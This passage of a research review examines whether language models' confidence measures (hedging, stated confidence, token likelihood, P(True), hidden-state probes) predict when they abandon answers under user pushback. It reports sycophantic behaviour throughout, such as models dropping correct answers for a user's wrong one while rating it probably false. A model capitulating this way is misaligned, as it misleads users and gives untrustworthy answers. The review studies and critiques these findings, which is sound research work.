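A model can also express doubt without being asked to rate its confidence, by using words such as "perhaps" or "might". *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such hedging in a first answer is associated with switching that answer later.

Earlier work on answer switching had mostly studied social pressure. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues reported that just asking "Are you sure?" could change many of a model's answers. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues argued that the human preference data used in training can reward agreeableness. Nikeghbal and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of an argument when no user openly disagrees.

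They first had models write unhedged arguments for the wrong options on 2,052 MMLU questions, in one, three, five or ten sentences. In a new session, they asked a model the question and, if it answered correctly, showed it one of these arguments. They told the model that the reasoning supported another choice and asked what the correct answer was "given this new reasoning". This wording expresses no personal disagreement, but it invites the model to change its answer.

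Across seven models, the switch rate ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. It rose by 7.1 percentage points on average, and by up to 18.7, when the prompt labeled the argument as one the model had written in an earlier session. In the advice experiments, such a label had instead made Gemma more likely to keep its first answer.

First answers that the models later abandoned were longer and had a higher density of hedging words than those they kept (p < 0.005 for both). Nikeghbal and colleagues describe these differences as correlations, not causes, and there are several reasons for caution.

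The researchers counted hedges by searching for strings of letters from a list that includes "but", "while", "yet" and "though". The search ignores word boundaries, so "distribution" counts as a hedge because it contains "but", and "thought" counts because it contains "though". Even the word "but" doesn't always express doubt, as in "Moscow is close, but the answer is Edinburgh".

Subject matter could also explain the correlation. Switch rates ranged from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes, and an answer about a moral dispute is likely to contain more qualifications than an answer about elementary mathematics. Differences between models could also explain it if the models that switch most also hedge most. Comparing answers from the same model on the same subject would help rule out both explanations.

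Hedging and a requested number are therefore different measures, and they can disagree. A model gives the number when asked directly how certain it is, and the scale limits its possible replies. Hedging is part of the answer the user reads, so it can be measured without asking the model anything more, but it varies with style, topic and length as well as doubt. A model may write "The answer is Edinburgh" without qualification and then give a confidence of 60%.

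Botas and colleagues offer a better way to measure the confidence expressed in ordinary prose. They show a response to two language models and ask each how much the speaker would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true. A price of 70 cents means an expressed confidence of 70%. They average the two prices if they differ by no more than 20 cents and otherwise discard the response. The ratings correlated at 0.77 with the consensus of human readers.

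So far, Botas and colleagues have used this method to measure a model's expressed confidence as an outcome, testing how far it follows the attitude in the user's message. Researchers could also apply it to first answers to test the finding about hedging without a word list.

### Stated confidence as commitment

Stated confidence might predict whether a model switches answers even if it predicts accuracy poorly. In a study by Kumaran that suggests why, a model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told it would have a choice later. The researcher then showed the model its answer again and let it either commit to the answer, which a fictitious user would then see, or abstain by saying "I don't know".

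Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well a model's confidence ratings separate answers it committed to from those it withheld, and how well the same ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating scale, the first AUROC was higher by 0.16 on average. For calibrated token probabilities, the average difference between the two was close to zero.

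This difference alone doesn't prove that the ratings measure something other than correctness. If a model commits to exactly the answers it rates at 70% or more, its ratings predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, even if they are a poor estimate of whether the answer is right.

To separate the two explanations, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that the calibrated token probability could predict. If ratings were only noisy estimates of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. For ratings given in phrases, the remainder still predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and dataset tested without reasoning, with a median AUROC of 0.64. Its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing.

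The test depends on token probabilities capturing the model's information about correctness, and they capture only part of it. But if the part of stated confidence that token probabilities don't explain contained more of this information, it should also have predicted correctness. Kumaran also changed how often Gemma 4 abstained by shifting its internal activations along a direction associated with stated confidence.

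*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports a compatible result from four models. Stated confidence was worse than calibrated token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but each measure helped to predict whether a model would abstain, even after the researchers had accounted for the other.

The confidence rating and the decision to commit may be linked partly because researchers obtain both by asking the model about an answer it can see, whereas the token probability comes from producing the answer. Some models may react in a characteristic way to any question about their own answers. That would weaken the case for an internal state of commitment, but stated confidence could still predict switching, since pushback also challenges an answer the model can see.

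In Wang and colleagues' tests, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. At confidence c, the expected score from answering is c − (1 − c)λ, so a model should answer only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% when λ is 1, 91% when it is 10, and 99% when it is 100.

The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty λ rose from 0.1 to 100, and their stated confidence hardly changed. GPT-5 nano's average confidence on HLE was only about 51%, yet at penalties of 10 or more its decisions matched this rule in just 19% of cases. Following its own confidence ratings would have raised its average score, divided by 1 + λ, from −0.69 to about zero. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

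This is compatible with Kumaran's finding because the two studies test different things. Kumaran tests whether a model withholds the answers it rated lower, while Wang and colleagues test whether it withholds more answers when the penalty for mistakes rises. A model could consistently withhold its lowest-rated answers and still use the same threshold whatever the penalty. The constant ratings don't settle the question either, since a penalty doesn't change the chance of a mistake.

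However, the setting matters, and a model that tends to stand by its answers in one setting may not do so in another. Kumaran's models without reasoning abstained on 6–83% of questions, depending on the model and dataset, while Wang and colleagues' models almost never did. Abstaining also differs from switching to the user's answer, because a model can readily withdraw a doubtful answer and still reject the user's false alternative.

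Neither study includes a user who disagrees, so the persuasion experiment is the closest direct test. All the answers in its table were right at the start, so a tendency to rate right answers higher than wrong ones can't explain why four models were initially more confident in the answers they kept. The models could have been more committed to those answers, but the questions could also have been easier, which may produce both higher ratings and firmer answers. Qwen 2.5-7B showed the opposite pattern, which neither explanation fits unless the mix of questions caused it.

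## What do probes of hidden states add?

Asking a model how sure it is adds text to the conversation, and the question can change the answer. A hidden-state probe avoids this because it uses activations the model computes anyway. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* suggests that models store a confidence estimate in their activations around the time they answer and retrieve it if someone asks, and that this estimate doesn't merely reflect the token probabilities. In principle, then, a researcher could measure confidence before the user pushes back, without asking the model for it. But what a probe measures depends on the labels used to train it, and several probes in sycophancy research detect something other than uncertainty.

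### Building a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token. The researcher picks a layer and a token, such as the last token of the answer, and records the list at that point for a few hundred questions or more. Each list then needs a label, for example 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Logistic regression finds the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels with the formula

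p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If h contained only 2 and 1, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5 and a constant of −0.25, the total would be 0.85 and p would be 0.70. Real lists are much longer (4,096 numbers per token in an 8-billion-parameter Llama). The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as the activations move along it. A simpler method finds the direction by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from the average for right ones. With either method, the researcher has to test the probe on questions not used in training.

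Wrong training labels can make a probe unreliable. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) compared two ways of deciding whether a model had given in. Searching the reply for the right answer's text gave rates of giving in that were 18 and 24 percentage points lower than those from a language model acting as judge. A model that gives up "Mars" for "Venus" often still mentions Mars, so a text search can miss that it gave in.

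### Correctness, stated confidence and deference

Researchers have trained probes to predict whether an answer is correct, what confidence the model will state, and whether the model will defer to the user. A deference probe doesn't measure uncertainty, since a model can defer even when it is confident in its answer.

Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, use "unwanted uncertainty" to mean a change from a right answer to a wrong one. This usage doesn't separate being unsure from switching answers, so unsure models switch more by definition. They hid a fact in a long text, had Llama 3.1 8B retrieve it, and asked the model whether it was sure. Disabling five attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, raised the share of "yes" replies from 67.5% to 82.5%. These heads may well affect how the model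 responds to doubt, but the experiment didn't measure how sure the model was beforehand.

Correctness probes don't always improve on simpler measures. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a probe of Gemma 3 27B's activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated token probability. The same activations explained 39% of the variance in the model's stated confidence and 58% in the calibrated probability. Those two confidence measures explained much less of each other's variance. The researchers took the activations just before the model wrote its answer, which may have made correctness harder to predict.

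A correctness probe may also be detecting whether the model judges its answer to be correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) proposes asking the model in a separate turn whether its answer is correct, then comparing activations in cases where that judgement is wrong. A probe that had learned the model's judgement might even predict capitulation better than one that had learned actual correctness, because a model could defend a wrong answer that it firmly judged to be right.

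### Accuracy and stated confidence at right angles

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the hidden-state directions that predict accuracy and stated confidence in three families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For accuracy, they asked each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers. For stated confidence, they used a separate prompt that asked the model how confident it was of answering correctly, without letting it answer the question itself. On unseen questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% in stated confidence.

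They then compared the two sets of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model's hidden states contain information about when it is likely to be wrong, but that the model does not use it when stating its confidence. If so, stated confidence and a correctness probe could rank the same answers quite differently, and the findings of a study of pushback could depend on which measure it used.

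However, probes with directions at right angles can still give correlated scores. Suppose two of the numbers in an activation have a correlation of 0.9, and each probe uses only one of them. The cosine between the probes' weights is zero, but their scores have a correlation of 0.9. Comparing the two probes' scores on the same questions would be a more direct test. The cosine also depends on the method, and it rose to 0.26 when Miao and Ungar used differences in averages instead of fitted weights.

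Miao and Ungar's figure fell to −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. This could matter for studies that ask for both at once, such as Huang, Kwak and An's persuasion experiment, in which Qwen 2.5-7B gave up its more confident answers more often. But the −0.63 comes from the base version of that model and concerns accuracy, not whether the model changes its answer. Miao and Ungar also varied stated confidence with prompts that told the model how confident to be, so part of the direction they found may represent that instruction.

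Adding the confidence direction to Llama 3.1 8B's activations at different strengths moved its average stated confidence on MMLU from 18.9% to 88.3%. Nobody then challenged the model's answers, so the experiment can't show whether the extra confidence would have made it keep them.

Kumaran found a similar separation between correctness and commitment. The direction that predicted whether an answer was right had a cosine of −0.01 with the direction that predicted whether the model would commit to the answer or abstain. The commitment signal was present after the model had answered, before it was told that it could abstain. Since pushback also tests whether a model will stand by an answer, a commitment probe might predict switching better than a correctness probe.

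### Does a model that agrees know the user is wrong?

A model that endorses a false claim may have failed to detect the error, or may have detected it and agreed anyway. Based on tests of twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that models detect the error.

In these tests, a user states a belief about the answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" Pandey trained a probe on 200 such messages to tell wrong beliefs from right ones, then tested it on 200 plain statements about other facts, half of them false. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for three models and 0.61 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the first three models, the activations therefore carry a similar signal of falsehood when a user asks for agreement and when the model evaluates a plain statement.

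The title claims more than this test can show. The training labels record whether the user was wrong, regardless of whether the model agreed, and the test statements involve no user. Suppose a model endorses 28% of false claims. A probe that detected every false claim the model rejected, but did no better than guessing on those the model endorsed, would still have an AUROC of 0.86 (0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.5). To support the title, the probe would have to detect false claims even when tested only on the ones the model endorsed.

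One of Pandey's appendices separates false claims the model endorsed from those it rejected. It converts the activations at each layer into the log-odds of one reply over its opposite and compares the two groups' averages. In Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, the gap was largest before the final layer and then shrank, which Pandey interprets as the model detecting the error and later overriding it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was largest at the final layer. But a gap between averages doesn't show whether the model favored the right verdict at any layer before endorsing a false claim.

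Pandey also disabled the attention heads that mattered most for both judging statements and responding to users. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on plain statements hardly changed (69% to 70%). This is good evidence that these heads help Gemma resist false claims. But in Qwen3-8B, which had agreed with every false claim, disabling such heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points, so they don't have the same role in every model.

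If models detected a user's error and agreed only to please the user, they should be more accurate when the user won't see the reply. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found little evidence of this. A user's false claim shifted the models' answers by a similar amount whether they were told that the user would see the reply or that only a private grader would. The models also followed false claims from other sources. They may still have had some internal signal of the error, but these results fit better with the models treating the claim as information than with their knowingly humoring the user.

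A probe that reliably detects errors may still be a poor guide to how often a model gives in. Pandey trained Mistral 7B on examples in which the preferred response disagreed with a mistaken user. The model's agreement with false claims fell from 28% to 2%, but the probe's AUROC for distinguishing true statements from false ones barely changed, from 0.844 to 0.836.

### Tracking a model's lean towards the user

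*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) used probes to track four small models while they reasoned about science questions. In each conversation, the user first mentioned doubts or personal concerns and then suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that a model got right in more than half of ten trials without this pressure.

Duszenko measured the effect of each sentence in the model's reasoning by having the model complete the reasoning 20 times from just before the sentence and 20 times from just after it. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of right answers by at least 50 percentage points. In one example, a user whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami asked which events are most common at the boundaries of tectonic plates, and suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. A sentence in the model's reasoning that mentioned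 the tsunami moved the log-odds of the right answer over the user's from 5.4 to −2.4.

Duszenko trained regressions to predict these log-odds from the activations at the end of each sentence. The table gives the share of variance (R²) explained by a linear model and by a small neural network. The last two columns show how accurately a linear probe and a classifier that uses only the words of the sentence detect anchors under a looser threshold of 20 percentage points. Chance accuracy is 50%.

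| Model | R², linear | R², neural network | Accuracy, probe | Accuracy, words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 0.14 | 0.58 | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.21 | 0.54 | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.28 | 0.48 | 75.2% | 72.3% |

Only the Llama model's probe did much better than the words alone, and Falcon's did worse. Duszenko suggests that Falcon stores the relevant information in components the probe didn't cover. The comparison with words alone covers only the classifiers, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.48 to 0.74 a regression on the text could match.

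These R² values also don't measure how well the model's uncertainty before the user's suggestion predicts whether it gives in. The log-odds reflect the model's preference after the suggestion, so they combine its original preference with the suggestion's effect.

Probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, ranging from 55% to 68%. Duszenko treats this as close to chance and concludes that agreement builds up during reasoning. But accuracy was at least 63% for three of the four models, so some of the information may have been present before reasoning began. Even this measurement was taken after the user applied pressure, because the prompt already contains the user's suggestion.

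### How a probe can look better than it is

Duszenko found 1,822 anchors for the Llama model, including the sentences that pushed it towards the right answer. The paper's percentages imply that these anchors came from only about 140 of the 509 conversations, or about 13 per conversation. If sentences from one conversation ended up in both the training and test sets, the probe could have scored well by recognising the conversation. Duszenko describes random splits but doesn't say whether they kept all the sentences from a conversation in the same set.

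Aamir and Bin Adil show how large this kind of error can be. They used four different objections to challenge Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B on their answers to trivia questions, and recorded the models' activations after each objection, just before the reply. They then looked for a "capitulation direction" in the activations that separated conversations where the model switched to a wrong answer from those where it kept the right one.

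In a pilot with 52 Qwen conversations about 13 questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to find it. But each activation contained 1,536 numbers, and with so many more numbers than conversations, some direction can separate almost any labels, even random ones. On questions the researchers had left out, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Leaving out single conversations would not have been enough, because the four conversations about a question are nearly identical until the objection.

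With the full sample of several hundred conversations per model, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama, well below the minimum of 0.70 that the researchers had set in advance for a useful direction. With shuffled labels, Qwen's AUROC averaged 0.504, with a standard deviation of 0.035. Qwen's 0.582 is slightly above the researchers' threshold of two standard deviations over that average, but it is the best of 28 layers, and the best of 28 independent draws from the shuffled distribution would average about 0.57. The best score expected by chance is probably lower than that because neighboring layers resemble each other, but 0.582 is still weak evidence of a real signal.

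*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of correctness probes, has the same flaw in how it chooses a layer. It reports the highest AUROC of any layer without checking that layer on fresh data, although it does keep all attempts at a problem together when it splits the data.

Aamir and Bin Adil showed that their method could detect a real difference by using it to tell conversations with an objection from conversations without one, which it did perfectly. Because objections are this easy to detect, a probe meant to detect capitulation might detect only the pushback if all the switches in a study came from conversations with pushback and many of the kept answers came from conversations without it.

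Their negative result is about detecting capitulation, not changing it. They planned to test whether removing the direction from the activations affected the models' behavior, but only if the direction passed the 0.70 threshold. It did not, so they never ran that test. The result also covers only very small models, and the title of another of their papers, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, suggests that larger ones differ.

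In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) report much higher accuracy. Their probe of one layer of Gemma 3 4B identified 99.6% of cases correctly. The timing of the measurements might explain part of the difference. Aamir and Bin Adil measured before the reply began. If Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues used activations from the model's second answer, their probe could have detected an apology already under way.

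A probe could also be highly accurate without having found the cause of the switching. Shifting activations along a direction from such a probe left Gemma's rate of abandoning right answers at about 41%, the same as without the shift. Shifting selected attention heads lowered the rate to 34.4%. Shifting activations along a direction associated with truthfulness improved Gemma's accuracy but hardly affected how often it gave in, further evidence that correctness and deference need separate probes.

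A probe should also work on material unlike its training data. *Social Priors* (2026) trained one on statements about cities and Spanish translations, then tested it without retraining in 15 models on 200 other statements. The AUROC was at least 0.94 in every model. But conversations may be harder. Pandey cites earlier work by Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues in which truth probes reached only 0.59 to 0.62 when applied to sycophancy in chat models.

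None of these experiments tests whether a correctness probe, applied before the pushback, predicts which answers a model will change. Aamir and Bin Adil's main comparison could not have tested this, because it compared conversations with the same question and first answer but different objections, so the model's uncertainty before the objection was always the same. A second version pooled the questions and could have picked up differences in uncertainty between them, but its AUROC was only 0.563 for Qwen and 0.583 for Llama. That version also looked at the model after the objection, and for a direction associated with switching rather than a measure of how likely the first answer was to be right. Tran's probe does target correctness, and Tran applies the same probe from one turn of a conversation to the next.

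## Do the measures agree on the same conversation?

Studies of pushback differ in their models, questions and objections as well as in how they measure uncertainty, so when two of them disagree, it is hard to tell whether the measure is the reason. Applying several measures to the same conversations avoids this problem. Researchers have already compared measures on single questions. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Mahaut and colleagues of stated confidence, sequence probability, P(True) and hidden-state probes. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Qwen2.5-14B's stated confidence rose with its token probabilities in 15 of 16 settings, but it often rose with entropy too, when it should have fallen. Tran extends the comparison to what happens after the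 user replies.

### Separating the objection from the suggested answer

Tran takes four measures at both the first and second answers in each conversation: stated confidence, sequence likelihood (the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities), P(True) and the correctness probe. Tran trains the probe on first answers and then freezes it, so the user's message cannot affect the probe's weights.

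The main experiment uses 200 questions from TriviaQA. Qwen2.5-7B, always choosing its most probable token, initially got 119 right and 81 wrong. Tran then kept the first answer the same and varied whether the user asked again, agreed or objected, and whether the user named an answer.

| User's reply | Right → wrong (of 119) | Wrong → right (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again, with a warning not to change needlessly | 5 | 0 |
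| "Again, briefly" | 12 | 4 |
| Agrees | 8 | 2 |
| Objects without naming an answer | 71 | 12 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| Only names a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 15 | 65 |
| Only names the right answer | 10 | 57 |

Tran concludes that naming an answer changes the model's answer and objecting does not. This describes corrections fairly, since the model corrected 70–80% of its mistakes when the user named the right answer and almost none when the user only asked again or agreed. But an objection that named no answer overturned 60% of the right answers, nearly as many as a wrong suggestion alone (65%), so the conclusion describes capitulation poorly. An objection combined with a wrong suggestion overturned only 25%. Open contradiction may make the model more careful, but the combined messages came from five templates with their own wording,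 which could also explain the difference.

The 15 right answers that seem to have been lost when the user supplied the right one are mostly scoring errors.

### How each measure changed

The table shows the average change in each measure from the first answer to the second.

| User's reply | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
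| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and names the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

Likelihood probably rises after a re-ask because the model's first answer is now in the transcript, and a model is more likely to repeat text that is already there. Showing Gemma its own answer also raised its confidence in the advice experiments.

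Stated confidence fell after every kind of reply, even when the user agreed or accuracy rose to 84.5%. Tran attributes this to the length of the conversation. The fall appeared in all six question sets that Tran gave to Qwen2.5-7B but in no other model family. In Phi-4, stated confidence rose after all four kinds of reply.

P(True) hardly changed unless the user proposed a wrong answer. For the 30 right answers that the model then abandoned, P(True) fell by 0.845 on average. A probability can't exceed 1, so the model's new answers had an average P(True) of at most 0.155. The model had adopted the user's answer while rating it as probably false, as one would expect if it gave in without being convinced. These 30 answers account for about half of the average fall. The rest came from answers that stayed wrong (−0.17) and, by subtraction, from right answers that the model kept (about −0.14).

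An average change near zero can also hide large rises and falls. When the user named the right answer, P(True) rose by 0.15 on the answers that became right and fell by 0.41 on those marked as becoming wrong.

The probe's results need more caution. In the main analysis, Tran applied the probe to the same questions it was trained on, and it perfectly separated right first answers from wrong ones, with an ECE of at most 0.002. Wrong answers therefore started with scores very close to 0 and right answers with scores very close to 1, so almost any change in the activations would raise the scores of wrong answers and lower those of right ones. Tran found this pattern. Scores rose by 0.38 on wrong answers the model kept after a re-ask and by 0.64 on wrong answers that the user corrected, and they fell by 0.35 on right answers the model abandoned under persuasion.

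Tran also trained probes on shuffled labels, and their scores stayed almost unchanged on Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers. This doesn't rule out the same artifact, because with shuffled labels the wrong answers start at a mixture of high and low scores, so rises and falls largely cancel. But on questions left out of training, the real probe's score still rose by 0.32 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.39) for the wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B kept after a re-ask. The rise was 0.20 in Llama-3-8B and too small to distinguish from zero in Qwen2-7B. The score fell in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4.

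Tran interprets the rise as a sign that the probe follows the answer a model keeps rather than the truth, and calls the probe a "persistence readout". In Kumaran's experiments, the measure that tracked commitment was stated confidence. Miao and Ungar's results also suggest that stated confidence can fail to match accuracy.

Tran goes further and argues that measures which respond to different messages can't all be estimates of a single underlying confidence. The averages alone don't establish this. If a longer transcript lowered every stated confidence by 0.10 and raised every likelihood by 0.14, both measures would still rank the answers in the same order as before. Opposite movement was also less common in individual conversations than the averages suggest. In the pilot, likelihood rose while stated confidence did not in 172 of 200 conversations, but stated confidence fell in only 51 of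 those 172.

### A wrong answer that survives a re-ask

Suppose a model wrongly says that Moscow is the furthest north of the four cities. The user asks it to answer again, and it repeats "Moscow". In Tran's main experiment, 81 wrong answers stayed wrong, 67 of them word for word the same. The table shows what a researcher might conclude from each measure alone. The changes in stated confidence and likelihood are averages over all 200 answers, while the other two measures cover only the wrong answers.

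| Measure | Change | What a researcher might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | −0.10 | Asking again made the model doubt its answer |
| Likelihood | +0.14 | Asking again made the model surer |
| P(True) | +0.01 | Asking again had no effect |
| Probe, on unseen questions | +0.32 | The answer is now more likely to be right |

The conclusion from the probe is false, because the answer is still wrong. The other three conclusions contradict one another, and a researcher studying whether "unsure" answers are easy to change would classify this conversation differently depending on the measure.

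Tran also let the model abstain on the third turn. It abstained on 94% of these wrong answers, which suggests that it was unsure of them, but also on 62% of the answers it had got right both times.

The model's later responses don't fit a simple scale from unsure to sure either. Asking again up to the tenth turn corrected only three of the 81 answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. The new-chat result is weak evidence of persistence, since a model that always writes its most probable token should give the same answer to the same question. But when the user supplied the right answer, the model accepted it in 75–95% of cases, depending on the phrasing.

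Tran found a similar result in two preregistered replications with other questions and models. Under the planned scoring method, every reply without an answer corrected less than 15% of the persistent errors. When a language model did the scoring instead, one reply to Llama-3-8B corrected exactly 15%.

The named answer could also come from a reference document instead of the user. A sentence retrieved from one corrected 67–76% of persistent errors if it contained the right answer and 2–12% if it did not. Sentences without the answer also made the four models abandon between 22% and 70% of their correct answers, even though nobody had objected to those answers.

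### Ranking and calibration after persuasion

Measures that move differently may still find wrong answers equally well. Tran tested this on the 195 conversations in which the user argued for a wrong answer and the model's stated confidence was readable both times. The probe's figures come from questions left out of its training.

| Measure | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
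| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.375 |
| Likelihood | 0.852 | 0.630 | 0.230 | 0.411 |
| Probe | 0.848 | 0.649 | 0.118 | 0.260 |
| P(True) | 0.852 | 0.862 | 0.220 | 0.203 |

Before the persuasion, stated confidence was barely better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. The other three measures were better and had about equal AUROCs, but they could still have given low scores to different answers and missed different errors. A study that sorted answers by likelihood might therefore have different conversations in its "unsure" group than a study that used P(True).

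After the pushback, likelihood and the probe were much worse at finding errors. A newly adopted wrong answer often repeats words the user has just written, which can give it a high likelihood. P(True) kept its ability to find errors because it fell sharply on those answers. Comparing the measures only after the pushback would therefore give a quite different ranking from comparing them before it.

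The ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew slightly, from 0.31 to 0.34. Average confidence went from 0.28 to 0.10 and accuracy from 0.59 to 0.44. The two measures can move in opposite directions because ECE adds up the gaps in all bins regardless of direction, whereas overconfident and underconfident bins partly cancel in the overall averages. The figures imply that overconfident bins contributed about 0.09 to ECE at first and 0.02 afterwards, and underconfident bins about 0.40 and then 0.36. The model had lowered its stated confidence until almost no bin was overconfident, and its accuracy had dropped closer to confidence levels that were already too low. Despite the lower ECE, neither change made stated confidence a better estimate of the chance of being right, although it did become better at ranking answers.

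### The same model in another study

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, also applied several measures to the same pushback conversations, including some with Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA. The user in these conversations sent one of eight kinds of message at random, such as "Are you certain about that?" or an insult, and only one kind named an alternative answer. The measures also included sampling agreement, but not a frozen probe. The table compares the ECE before and after pushback in the two studies.

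| Measure | Tran | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.44 → 0.58 |
| Likelihood | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.33 |
| P(True) | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.31 → 0.38 |
| Sampling agreement | – | 0.15 → 0.26 |

The studies agree about likelihood but not about stated confidence, even though they use the same model and source of questions. This is possibly because the model was underconfident in Tran's conversations and overconfident in Zhang and colleagues'. If accuracy falls from 60% to 45% while stated confidence stays at 90%, the gap between confidence and accuracy widens from 30 points to 45. If stated confidence stays at 30%, the gap narrows from 30 points to 15. The studies use different objections and different prompts to ask for confidence, so comparing the average stated confidence in both would be a first test of this explanation. *Same Answer, Different Confidence*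 (2026) reports a related problem, that the way researchers set up a comparison of stated and token confidence can change which looks better, even for identical answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions. On average across the nine combinations, pushback raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 10.8 percentage points when confidence was measured by likelihood, 10.7 by stated confidence, 6.3 by P(True) and 3.6 by sampling agreement. The measure therefore affects how much pushback seems to harm calibration, but ECE fell in only three of the 36 individual comparisons.

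They also trained a small neural network on hidden states from every turn of such conversations. On Qwen2.5-7B's trivia answers, the network's ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.03 after pushback, while the ECE of Tran's frozen probe rose from 0.12 to 0.26. Part of the probe's increase may therefore come from applying it to a kind of conversation that wasn't in its training data. The network's scores may still be a weak guide to whether an individual answer is right. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.21 over all turns, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% every time.

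P(True) isn't always as steady as it was in Tran's re-asks. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gave models hints over several turns, and some of the hints contained no useful information. In an open-ended guessing game, these empty hints raised P(True) by 14.6 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 11.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Sampling agreement generally followed the information in the hints better than stated confidence did, though empty hints affected it too. Nobody objected to the models' answers in these conversations, so the rises can't be a response to pressure.

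### Which first-turn measure predicts a switch?

Tran's results show how the measures change after a user's message, but not which measure, taken before the message, best predicts capitulation. The model abandoned 30 of its 119 initially correct answers when the user objected and named a wrong answer. A researcher could use the same data to test how well each first-turn score separates those 30 from the other 89. Repeating the test on the conversations where the question was only asked again would show how much of any relationship exists without pressure.

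One of the two hypotheses in Tran's preregistered pilot came close to this. It was that the frozen probe would be better than stated confidence at predicting which answers were right after misleading persuasion. The probe's advantage was only 0.06, with an interval that included zero, so the result missed its target. Even a clear success would have been hard to interpret, because the persuasion corrected no wrong answers in the main experiment. Any answer that was right afterwards must have been right before, so a score could predict it just by detecting correctness. The other hypothesis was that persuasion would raise stated confidence, which instead fell by 0.17.

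The probe did not predict which persistent errors survive when the user supplies the right answer, though it might be expected to if it measured how firmly a model holds an answer. Its AUROC was 0.39 for Llama-3-8B, 0.49 for Mistral 7B and 0.62 for Qwen2.5-32B, none clearly different from 0.5. However, these models do not include Qwen2.5-7B, for which Tran's interpretation has the best evidence.

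Tran describes the results as exploratory, except for the replications on persistent errors. They come from one author's work on short English questions, mostly with open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table of AUROC and ECE covers only one model, one set of questions and one kind of message. In tests on four other models, P(True) again hardly changed after a re-ask. Likelihood rose in three of the four, but the probe's average score fell in three.

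An older study, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024), compared two measures more directly as predictors of whether a model keeps its answer. It asked GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 to judge logical arguments and answer questions about causes, then told them "Please think again carefully". For both GPT models, a higher token probability for the first answer was strongly associated with keeping it.

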